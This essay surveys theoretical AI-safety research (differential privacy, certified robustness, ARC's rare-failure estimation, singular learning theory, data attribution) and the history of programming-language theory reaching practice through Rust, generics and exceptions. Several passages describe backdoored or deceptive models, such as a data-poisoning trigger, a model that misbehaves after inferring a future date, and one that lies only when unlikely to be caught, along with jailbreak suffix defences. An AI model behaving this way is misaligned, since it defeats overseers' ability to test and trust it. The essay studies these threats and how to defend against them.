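Safety progress has no agreed unit, but one can roughly measure theory's contribution by what people can now predict, bound or fix that they could not before, and by how large a model they can do it on. Theory does best on two fairly narrow problems: models that reveal private training data, and tiny changes to an input that make a model misjudge it. Theories aimed at rare or hidden misbehaviour have had their clearest successes on much smaller networks.

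### Privacy and robustness guarantees

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single example, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

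Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect a model. If its parameters, ε and δ, are small, the model would have come out much the same without the example, so inspecting the model reveals little about it. A version of gradient descent published in 2016 provides this protection by shortening any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adding enough random noise to the sum to mask each example's effect on the weights. Google has used differential privacy to train word-prediction models for its phone keyboard since about 2022, sixteen years after the concept was defined.

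In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with differential privacy at ε = 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. The guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens. If an attacker starts out 50% confident that a passage was in the training text, studying the model can multiply the odds by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises that confidence to at most 88%, ignoring δ. Google's researchers also gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of training passages and found no sign that it could continue them from memory.

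The guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. On a trivia test, VaultGemma scored about 11%, while Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, scored 40%. On a test of physical common sense, VaultGemma scored 68% and Gemma 3 scored 74%. The two models also differ in design and training, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google said VaultGemma's overall quality was comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

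In principle, differential privacy also limits what an attacker can do by planting text in the training data. But the limit weakens quickly as the attacker plants more passages, because the guarantee for k passages replaces ε with at least kε. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models with up to 13 billion weights a hidden trigger. For 250 passages, VaultGemma's guarantee allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^500, which is too large to rule anything out.

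Certified robustness deals with attacks on a finished model. An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put on a firm footing in 2019, adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and outputs the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer comes up with probability p. If an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. In the worst case, p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where r is the size of the shift and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

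r < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the safe distance is 0.58. The theorem does not depend on what is inside the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size, although estimating p requires many noisy copies of each image.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen's team certified correct answers for 49% of test images against shifts of up to 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used the same theorem and reached 71% by removing the noise before classifying the images. They removed it with a 552-million-weight diffusion model, the kind of network used in image generators. The improvement came from better networks, which other researchers had built for other purposes, largely by experiment.

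These certificates cover very small changes. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and the size of a shift is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A shift of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each number by 0.0013, a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Turning the picture slightly or putting a sticker on the object produces a far larger shift.

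People who attack chatbots have even more freedom, since they can rewrite a request completely. One certified defence, from 2023, handles attackers who append a string of up to 20 tokens to a harmful request. It deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on, and runs a safety filter on every version. One version must be the original request, so the defence catches every harmful request that the filter would have caught without the string. The guarantee does not cover rephrased requests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters trained on machine-written examples had cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. These filters have no guarantee, but they address attacks that people actually use.

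### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Theorists at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organization, are trying to estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in any practical number of tests. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, defines the problem as estimating how often an exactly defined catastrophe happens when a given model runs on a given distribution of inputs, if the catastrophe is too rare to find by sampling. Such rates matter because they can rise sharply when conditions change.

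Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A tester could forge newspaper articles from 2032, but the model might detect a mistake, such as an implausible president. With a good estimator, the tester could fill in the doubtful details at random. The combinations that fool the model might be too rare for sampling to find, but an estimator that used the model's internal structure could still detect them.

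The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how analyzing a network's structure can help estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but a few million are enough to estimate the three separate rates. If the analysis is wrong and the conditions are not independent, the estimate could be far too low.

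ARC first tried this on language models with one to four layers and at most about a million weights. The harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was the model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree". The researchers picked tokens that received the highest score on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best structural method split the model's final internal state for each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part as though they were independent, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones.

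The structural method was better than plain sampling but worse than searching for bad inputs. The search methods used gradients to find tokens that made the event more likely, drew inputs containing more of those tokens, and corrected the estimate for this oversampling. Hilton concedes that the line between the two approaches was blurred. The structural method looked only at the last layer, and the search methods also used the network's internals to calculate gradients.

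### The matching sampling principle

ARC then turned to theory and simpler networks. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whatever sampling can estimate, a "mechanistic" method can estimate at least as well without treating the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest. Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's output. According to the conjecture, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in about the same time. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure, as long as the explanation is not much longer than the list of the network's weights.

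The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no information about the network that connects those hundred inputs with the others. It could give 1 only if it had an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

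This strictness is meant to deal with deceptive models, because any method that extrapolates from the inputs people have checked would fail on them. ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations, which might be as large and as unreadable as the network. One algorithm would build the explanation during training and another would use it. If this took as much computation as the training, the total computation for a model would double, which ARC considers a small increase.

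### Random networks and trained ones

The clearest success so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks whose inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, which is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation s that depends only on the weights. If the layer then replaces negative values with zero, the neuron's average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, which one can calculate from the weights without running the network.

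Later layers are harder because they add up numbers that are no longer independent or normally distributed. The method describes the distribution of these numbers with statistics called cumulants. The first two are the mean and the covariance, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The method calculates each layer's cumulants up to order K from those of the layer before. For networks of a fixed depth, the squared error shrinks as 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons in each layer.

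Wu and colleagues proved that, for random networks with polynomial activation functions, a refined version beats sampling by a factor proportional to n when the target error is small enough. They tested it on networks with 256 neurons per layer and the more common activation function that sets negative values to zero. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The theory was essential to the design. When the team removed two corrections derived from their error analysis, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

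The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 runs of a network, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually find no cases. For probabilities down to about two in a hundred million, the method still outperformed every alternative the team tried.

An efficient way to estimate a network's average loss could also speed up capabilities, because developers could use it for training. Wu and colleagues used their method to train a very small network to imitate another, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent. They hope such training would instead produce safer models, by penalizing a dangerous event that never occurred in any training example.

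A random network has not learned anything, so it has no hidden behavior to find. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) solved other problems in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, such as estimating how many true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but these also involve no learned parameters.

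*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how much harder learned weights are to analyze. Some of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and ARC's researchers tried to estimate the networks' accuracy from their weights.

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy of the network | Estimate from the weights |
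|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none as efficient as sampling |

The smallest network provides an example of a complete analysis. Given the numbers x₀ and x₁, it picks a position according to the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in different regions of the plane. A correct network would switch its answer exactly where x₀ = x₁. In the two regions where this network can err, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so it errs only in a thin sliver that makes up 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about one case in 13,000. This is close to the measured error rate.

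This approach checks the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation. For the 432-weight network, the researchers worked out what several neurons do and used the idea to hand-build a larger network that is 99% accurate. But they could not account for most of the other neurons. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on the 432-weight network as a major breakthrough. By comparison, its method for random networks beat sampling on networks with about 330,000 weights.

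ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. By late 2025 it had made substantial progress but had no complete solution.

### An open contest and a failed conjecture

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened its problem to the public. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, it acknowledges that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and invites better ones for random networks with eight hidden layers. AIcrowd hosted the contest, offered $100,000 in prizes for the final phase, and allowed any method, including sampling. Each entry could use up to 34 billion operations per network, enough to run the network about 33,000 times.

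ARC expects the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, but some contestants did well with it. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* (2026) reports that, in the first phase, improving the sampling gave better results than refining an analytic method. The entry paired every input with its negative and adjusted the whole set so that its covariance was exactly right. The adjustment took almost no extra computation and halved the error. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that blended three parts analytic estimate with one part sampling. The blend did better than either method alone on networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. These reports cover individual entries, not the final ranking. They suggest that structure helps even at 16 layers, but not that sampling is obsolete.

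A setback followed in December. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of ARC's, and that they checked the counterexample in Lean. The squared error of sampling after n samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over n grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the corresponding sum stays finite. Had this been true, researchers could have looked for estimators with this precise property instead of relying on the vague word "mechanistic". The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle. Hilton and colleagues had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and now consider that a strategic mistake, partly because it was predictable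 that AI systems would soon be able to settle such a formal problem for them.

### What ARC's plan still lacks

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, sets out the Alignment Research Center's whole plan. ARC would detect structure as training adds it to a model, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe on realistic inputs, and train the model to lower that probability. ARC has estimators for several kinds of random network, but it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of detecting structure and turning it into advice.

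ARC wants to monitor training because a finished network might be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that people can learn nothing more from reading the code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, only a record of how training produced them would help.

Real data pose another problem, which a former ARC researcher considers the most likely point of failure. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and no analysis of its weights could explain the political history behind that. An explanation of the model therefore has to assume some facts about the data. But if it can also assume that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will fail to detect a deceptive model.

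ARC's current answer is to explain everything the network computes and to accept without explanation only simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" would need an explanation, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. The distinction is reasonable, but ARC has not tested it. It plans to do so once it can explain networks that work in purely mathematical settings.

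ARC's leaders give their most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI systems can do the work better than people. They also think that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance they will find out within a year. A 10% chance could still justify the work, because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has yet used mechanistic estimation to find or fix a failure in a deployed model.

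### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory has reached larger trained networks, but with less precise results. Its central formula concerns free energy, which measures how strongly a Bayesian learner disfavours a region of possible weights after n examples:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

L is the average training loss at the best setting in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, is smaller when more of the nearby settings have almost the same loss. Specifically, the fraction of nearby settings whose loss is within t of the best shrinks as t^λ. The learner assigns the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy.

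Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complicated one but a learning coefficient 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 units to its free energy and the lower coefficient subtracts 69, so the learner adopts the simple solution. After about 9,100 examples, the effect of the loss is larger, so the learner switches to the complicated solution. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in sudden stages.

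The formula also applies to the coin-collecting agent. Its two possible behaviours have the same loss in training, so a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower λ, by a factor of n raised to the difference in λ. More examples of the same kind strengthen this preference, even if people want the other behaviour.

Researchers estimate λ for a trained network by taking many small random steps around its weights and measuring how much the loss rises. In a 2025 paper, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues did this throughout the training of a language model with about three million weights. Changes in λ marked stages of learning, including one in which the model learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. In another 2025 study, on the larger public Pythia models, estimates of λ closely tracked how far the models could be compressed.

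*Patterning* (George Wang and Murfet, January 2026) contains the result most relevant to safety. They measured how a network's internal structure responds to small changes in its training data, then worked backwards to find data that would produce the structure they wanted. In a small language model, they used this method to speed up or delay the formation of a known circuit. In a bracket-matching task where several algorithms score perfectly in training, they could choose which one the network learned. Alignment requires this kind of choice between solutions that look alike in training. But the task was artificial and the possible algorithms were already known, and nobody has shown that the method works for honesty in a large model.

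### Tracing behaviour to training data

Data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour would change if some of its training examples were removed, without retraining it. The classical tool, the influence function, comes from statistics. If training has settled at the lowest point of the loss, removing one of n examples changes a measured behaviour f by about

(1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ,

where ∇f is the gradient of the behaviour, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that example, and H is a table of the loss's second derivatives. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Large networks also rarely settle at a single lowest point, so the formula's assumptions do not hold exactly.

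In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation to estimate how much individual training passages influenced the output of language models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential passages often shared only words with the output in small models, but more often shared its ideas in large ones. The team also found that a passage lost nearly all its influence when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt and answer. This helped explain why a model that has learned "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A".

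Tyler Chang and colleagues (2024) traced facts through 160 billion tokens of training text for a model with 8 billion weights. Their influence method was best at finding passages that changed the model's answers, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the facts. A developer therefore could not have found the influential text just by looking for relevant text.

Two methods from 2025 rely less on H. One, from researchers in singular learning theory, makes small random changes to the weights and checks whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. It works on models with billions of weights. The other, MAGIC, by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, calculates gradients through the entire training run. It predicts the effect of removing a small part of the data almost exactly, but has to repeat the calculation for each behaviour being studied.

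Data attribution has been applied to larger language models than any other contribution theory has made to understanding how they behave. It lets researchers predict the results of experiments that would be too expensive to run. But it works only for behaviour that someone has already noticed and can measure, so it cannot reveal unknown failures.

### What experiments have achieved without theory

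Experimental methods have had more success with failures that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such failures to reduce in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with requests designed to get around safeguards. Each agent worked on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed training data and a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and kept trying to improve its safety test scores without making the model less capable.

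The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The gains held on a safety test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations where an auditor probed the model, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, worked less well. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. This work did not require a theory of why the models misbehaved or why the new training worked.

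Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests for them already existed, and such tests make trial and error possible. A model that lies less on a deception test has improved in a way that matters to its users. But a model that lies only when it is unlikely to be caught could get the same score as an honest one. ARC's estimators are meant to distinguish between these two models, but the largest trained network on which they have matched sampling has 32 weights.

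## How long programming-language theory took to reach practice

The value of methods like ARC's depends on how long they will take to reach the systems people use. Deep learning theory is too young to give a reliable estimate, but programming-language theory is old enough. It describes mathematically what programs mean and which mistakes a compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) can catch before the program runs. Some of its ideas took decades to reach ordinary programmers. Depending on the idea, the benefit was programs that were safer, faster, or quicker to write.

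### How to date a lag

In the early 1980s the US Department of Defense worried that new software methods were reaching it too slowly. Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, collected case histories to find out how long a new idea took to become common practice. They divided each history into six phases:

1. Basic research: people explore ideas and identify the problem.
2. Concept formulation: a key idea circulates informally, and solutions to parts of the problem appear.
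3. Development and extension: a paper or demonstration presents a clear solution, and people first try it out.
4. Internal enhancement and exploration: the developers use it on real problems and write training materials.
5. External enhancement and exploration: people outside the original group do the same.
6. Popularization: there is a production-quality version, which spreads to 40% and then 70% of the community.

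On this scale, an idea's lag starts around phase 2 or 3 and ends somewhere in phase 6. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) reports that going from basic research to popularization took 11 years in the fastest case, 23 in the slowest and 17 on average. Going from a working technology to popularization took about 7.5 years, so more than half of the average wait was spent turning the idea into something that worked.

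Summaries of these figures differ. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, counts the 23 years in the longest case from concept formulation, which would make the full time to practice longer. Pfleeger and Locklear also seem to disagree about the number of cases. Pfleeger lists 17 technologies, including compiler construction, Unix and an Air Force regulation. Locklear mentions 17 technologies in one place and 14 case studies in another, and gives the phase reached for 14. The most likely explanation is that Redwine and Riddle named 17 technologies but dated only 14. For example, "automated software environments" appears in both summaries without a reported phase.

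Only six of the 14 had reached popularization by 1985. How long the other eight would take was still unknown, so an average over the six would leave out the slowest. Ideas that never caught on are even less likely to appear in a collection of case histories. Seventeen years is therefore closer to the time a successful idea takes than to the time one should expect for a newly published idea.

Redwine and Riddle were more interested in what speeds up the process. They thought it virtually pointless to promote a technology unless it was well worked out and met a need that people recognized. It also had to be adaptable to its users' habits and come with training, reports of good experience and committed managers. High costs and practitioners who felt threatened slowed adoption. Adoption was faster when the technology was simple or extended something people already used, and a strong unmet demand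 could make it almost immediate. Most of these conditions have little to do with the quality of the theory. Redwine and Riddle also warned that they had too few cases to establish a typical one, and that predicting one technology's timeline from those of others would be difficult or impossible.

In software architecture, the study of how to organize large programs, the estimated time from concept to popular use depends heavily on who chooses the dates. Shaw and Clements (2006), in *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, dated the field's basic research from 1985, concept formulation from 1992 and popularization from 2000, and concluded that it had matured "pretty much right on schedule". They cautioned that the phases overlap and that publications appear some time after the work they describe. *Revisiting Abstractions for Software Architecture and Tools to Support Them* (2025), a retrospective,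 dates concept formation from 1989 and popularization from 2008. The gap between those two phases is therefore 8 years in the 2006 paper and 19 years in the 2025 one.

### What ownership prevents

Rust, the language into which Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to translate old C programs, is the best-known recent case of theory reaching programmers. Its central idea, ownership, deals with a kind of mistake that has troubled C and C++ for decades. The following program contains one:

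```rust
let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(40);
println!("{first}");
```

The first line creates a list of three numbers. The second stores the address of the first number, the third adds a fourth number to the list, and the last prints whatever is at the stored address. The list has room for only three numbers, so adding a fourth copies the list to a larger stretch of memory and frees the old one. The stored address still points to the old memory, which may now contain something else. An equivalent C++ program compiles without errors and might print 10, print nonsense or crash. An attacker who can influence what is written to the freed memory can sometimes take over the program.

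The Rust compiler rejects the third line. In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value until then. At any moment, a value can have either any number of borrowers that only read it or a single borrower that can change it. Here `first` is still borrowing the list to read it when `push` would change it. The same rule stops two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) from changing a value simultaneously.

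Programmers could already avoid most such mistakes with garbage collection, in which the running program regularly finds and frees memory it no longer needs. Lisp had it by about 1960, and Java made it common in the 1990s. But garbage collection takes time and memory and can interrupt a program at awkward moments, so developers of operating systems and browsers mostly stayed with C and C++. Ownership provides similar protection without a garbage collector, because the compiler checks memory use before the program runs.

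### From linear logic to Rust

The mathematics began in 1987, when the logician Jean-Yves Girard published linear logic. A proof in linear logic must use each assumption exactly once, whereas a proof in ordinary logic can use an assumption any number of times. In 1990 Philip Wadler applied linear logic to programs. If only one part of a program can use a value, that part can safely overwrite the value in place, because nothing else needs the old version.

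In 1994 Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin showed how a compiler could sort values into regions of memory and work out when the program could free each region. In 1998 David Clarke, John Potter and James Noble proposed ownership types to control aliases, which are different references to the same piece of memory. In their system, one object owns others, and references from outside cannot bypass the owner. Cyclone, a safe variant of C from AT&T and Cornell University, brought regions close to everyday programming in 2002. Each pointer's type recorded the region it pointed into, and the compiler rejected any use of a pointer after the program had freed that region.

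Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla, started Rust as a personal project in 2006. Mozilla began sponsoring it in 2009, and the first stable version came out in May 2015. The design did not follow directly from the theory. Early versions relied partly on garbage collection, and the current borrowing rules took shape only around 2012.

Rust's developers keep a list of research papers that influenced them, including the work on regions and Cyclone and a later paper that Clarke co-wrote. Next to another paper about controlling aliases, they note that they tried something similar and abandoned it. The connection to theory is well documented, but less direct than the dates alone suggest.

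The length of the lag depends on which events mark its start and end. Google announced in April 2021 that developers could use Rust for the Android operating system itself, which is a better sign of routine use than a language's first release.

| Starting point | Year | Years to stable Rust (2015) | Years to Android support (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logic | 1987 | 28 | 34 |
| Linear types for programs | 1990 | 25 | 31 |
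| Regions | 1994 | 21 | 27 |
| Ownership types | 1998 | 17 | 23 |
| Regions in Cyclone | 2002 | 13 | 19 |

Theory took about two decades to reach Android through Rust, measured from the papers of 1998 and 2002. Those papers come much closer to what Rust does than Girard's 1987 paper on linear logic, which is a poor starting point because a programmer who read it would not have learned how to manage memory.

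Cyclone prevented many of the same mistakes before Rust did, but it remained a research project and its developers eventually stopped supporting it. Rust had good tools and documentation, and the backing of a company that wanted a faster and safer browser. Redwine and Riddle considered these conditions essential. They also noticed that abstract concepts mature quickly among specialists but spread only once most people have a technique, and perhaps a tool, they can use. Some of the delay was still intellectual, since Rust's designers spent years finding rules strict enough to be safe but loose enough for programmers to accept.

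### The proof came after the release

A type system is sound if the compiler never accepts a program that breaks the system's guarantees. When Rust became stable in 2015, nobody had proved that its type system was sound. There was good reason to worry, because a few weeks before the release a contributor had found that a standard feature for running threads was unsafe. The feature relied on cleanup code always running, but a programmer could prevent that without using anything Rust marked as unsafe. The developers withdrew the feature, and an improved version reached stable Rust only in 2022.

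Ralf Jung and colleagues published the first machine-checked soundness proof for a substantial part of Rust at the start of 2018, in a project called RustBelt. The main difficulty was that Rust's libraries contain code marked "unsafe", which can do things the compiler cannot check. Programmers need unsafe code to write some basic data structures efficiently. Jung's team worked out what each library must guarantee to keep programs that use it safe, then proved that several important libraries do.

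While working on the proof, Jung found an error in one of Rust's lock libraries. A lock is supposed to let only one thread at a time use the data it protects. The compiler had inferred that threads could share a certain object in the library whenever it was safe to pass the data from one thread to another. That condition was too weak, so two threads could change the same data at once in code that looked safe. A 2020 proof using a more realistic model of how processors order memory operations exposed a similar error in a library for sharing data between threads.

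Both errors were in libraries, and developers could correct them without changing the basic rules. The theory of ownership came before Rust, but the proof that Rust's version works came almost three years after the release, and programmers benefited from the rules in the meantime. For AI safety, this suggests that a theoretical idea can be useful before anyone has proved that it works as intended, at least if mistakes can be corrected afterwards. Rust's developers could correct theirs by issuing a new version, but the one-chance argument is about failures that nobody could correct afterwards.

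The proof also covers only a simplified version of the language, not the actual compiler. A flaw reported in 2015 lets a program get around the rules on how long it may borrow data. It was still open in 2024, when programmers used it to write a joke library that causes memory errors in supposedly safe code. Nobody is likely to write such code by accident, but the proof does not rule out flaws in what the simplified version omits. Proving that a whole program does what its specification requires is a different and harder task.

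### What Android gained

Google has published the best figures on how well ownership works in practice. In 2019, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. That share fell to 24% by 2024, and Jeff Vander Stoep of Google's Android team reported in November 2025 that it had fallen below 20% for the first time. The number of such flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share didn't shrink only because more flaws of other kinds were found.

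Flaws are most common in new code, so Google achieved this by writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of its old code alone. Some of the improvement came from Java and Kotlin, which use garbage collection, and some from better testing. Comparing Rust with C and C++ gives more specific evidence about Rust. By late 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. Researchers have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, which exaggerates the difference but is very unlikely to account for a factor of several thousand.

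Rust also made the developers faster. For changes of similar size, Google undid Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. Rust programs run about as fast as C++ programs. Ownership has therefore helped both safety and speed. Its largest effect was on safety, but it had that effect by removing the slowdown that had kept safer languages out of operating systems. Companies would probably not have accepted Rust if it had made their products noticeably slower.

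### Generics, which were ready long before Java had them

Generics let a programmer write code once, such as code to sort a list, and use it for every kind of list while the compiler checks each use. Before Java had generics, a list could contain anything. A programmer could put a number into a list of names by mistake, and the program would fail only when it later tried to treat the number as a name, perhaps on a customer's machine. With generics, the programmer declares a list of names and the compiler rejects the number.

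Girard in 1972 and John Reynolds in 1974 independently gave this idea an exact mathematical form. Robin Milner built a version into the language ML (the name is unrelated to machine learning), and proved in 1978 that programs that pass its type checker cannot make this sort of error. His method also worked out most types automatically, so programmers did not have to write them.

Ryder, Soffa and Burnett (2005), in *The Impact of Software Engineering Research on Modern Programming Languages*, trace how generics then spread. The research language CLU had generics in the 1970s and so did Ada, which the US Department of Defense commissioned for its own software. Bjarne Stroustrup presented a version for C++ in 1988. Java added generics in 2004, 30 years after Reynolds's paper, and Google's Go language added them in 2022, 48 years after the paper. The length of the lag therefore depends on which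 programmers one means.

A group that included Wadler had demonstrated a workable design for Java generics by 1998, but it did not reach the official language until 2004, partly because existing programs had to keep working. Java's designers were not waiting for a proof, and researchers had already proved a small core of the design sound in 1999. The final version, however, added a feature that the core did not contain. In 2016 Nada Amin and Ross Tate showed that this feature, combined with null, Java's value for "nothing", let a program treat a number as a piece of text without a compiler error. A check at run time still stops the program before it does damage. Java's proof came before its release and Rust's came after, but in both languages the problems came from details that the proofs' models left out.

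Generics mainly improved safety, since they let programmers catch errors that users would otherwise run into. Ryder and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment by John Gannon that gives some support for this kind of benefit. Programmers caught a larger share of their errors before finishing when they declared types and the compiler checked them, and the least experienced gained most. The effect of generics on running speed varies by language. Java discards the type information before the program runs and gains little speed, whereas C++ produces separate code for each type, which can be considerably faster.

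### Exceptions, which practice had first

Exceptions followed the opposite route. They let a programmer specify how a program responds to unusual events, such as a missing file or a number too large to store. As Ryder and colleagues recount, Lisp had an early form, and IBM's language PL/I offered a more general one in the mid-1960s, with 23 predefined conditions. PL/I's version was difficult to use because the response to a condition depended on what the program had done earlier, not on where the condition appeared in the text, and programmers often had to pass information to that response through variables shared by the whole program.

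Research then helped to repair exception handling. In a 1975 paper, John Goodenough classified the uses of exceptions and argued for attaching each response to a definite part of the program's text. The designers of CLU credited the paper. Ada's designers used its classification but rejected its option of resuming the interrupted operation, because resumption would have made programs harder to prove correct and for a compiler to speed up. Like Ada, C++ and Java end the operation instead.

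These were careful analyses of practice. A mathematical theory followed in 1989, when Eugenio Moggi showed that exceptions, changes to memory and several other features share one structure. In his theory, a program that takes an input of type A and should return a B, but may fail with an error of type E, is a function from A to B + E, where the plus sign means "one or the other". In 2009 Gordon Plotkin and Matija Pretnar extended this theory to handlers, the code that responds to an exception. They also covered handlers that send back a value and let the program continue, the option that Ada had rejected. OCaml added such handlers in December 2022, and programmers use them mainly to run many tasks at once.

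The theory appeared about 25 years after PL/I had exceptions, which fits LeCun's claim that understanding follows engineering. But it also led to a new feature, 13 years after Plotkin and Pretnar's paper. So far that feature has mostly helped programmers do more rather than make fewer mistakes.

Exceptions have a mixed safety record. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch. Its navigation software, written in Ada, had tried to store a number that was too large, which raised an exception that it had no code to handle. The specification required the computer to shut down in that case, and the backup had already done the same. Goodenough had also wanted the compiler to check that programmers deal with every exception. Java adopted such a check about twenty years later, but many programmers found it a nuisance, and the designers of C# and Kotlin left it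 out.

### Influence in both directions

Ryder and colleagues describe the relationship between research and language design as symbiotic, and the class, the basis of object-oriented programming, is their strongest example. The designers of Simula 67 were writing simulations and noticed that the processes they simulated shared many properties, so they let one kind of object inherit from another. In the 1970s, academic researchers took up the idea and added strict rules about which code may access an object's data. Stroustrup, who had used Simula, combined inheritance with these rules in C++, which became widely used in the 1980s. Theory and practice each improved on the other's last version, so there is no good answer to which came first.

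The evidence comes from publications and interviews with seven language designers. Tim Lindholm, who worked on Java, said that some of its concepts had been around for 20 years. Niklaus Wirth, who designed Pascal, knew that certain features were unsafe but kept them because programmers would not have accepted the language otherwise. Tucker Taft recalled that the designers of Ada 95 often complained about the lack of real research into whether design choices helped, and had to rely on experience and thought experiments.

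Like Redwine and Riddle's study, this one could not find theories that led nowhere, because Ryder and colleagues started from features of successful languages and searched backwards for their origins. Their dates can therefore show how long successful ideas took, but not how likely an idea was to succeed. Where they lacked direct evidence of influence, they sometimes inferred it from the order of publication. They also looked for the influence of software engineering research in general, only part of which is mathematical.

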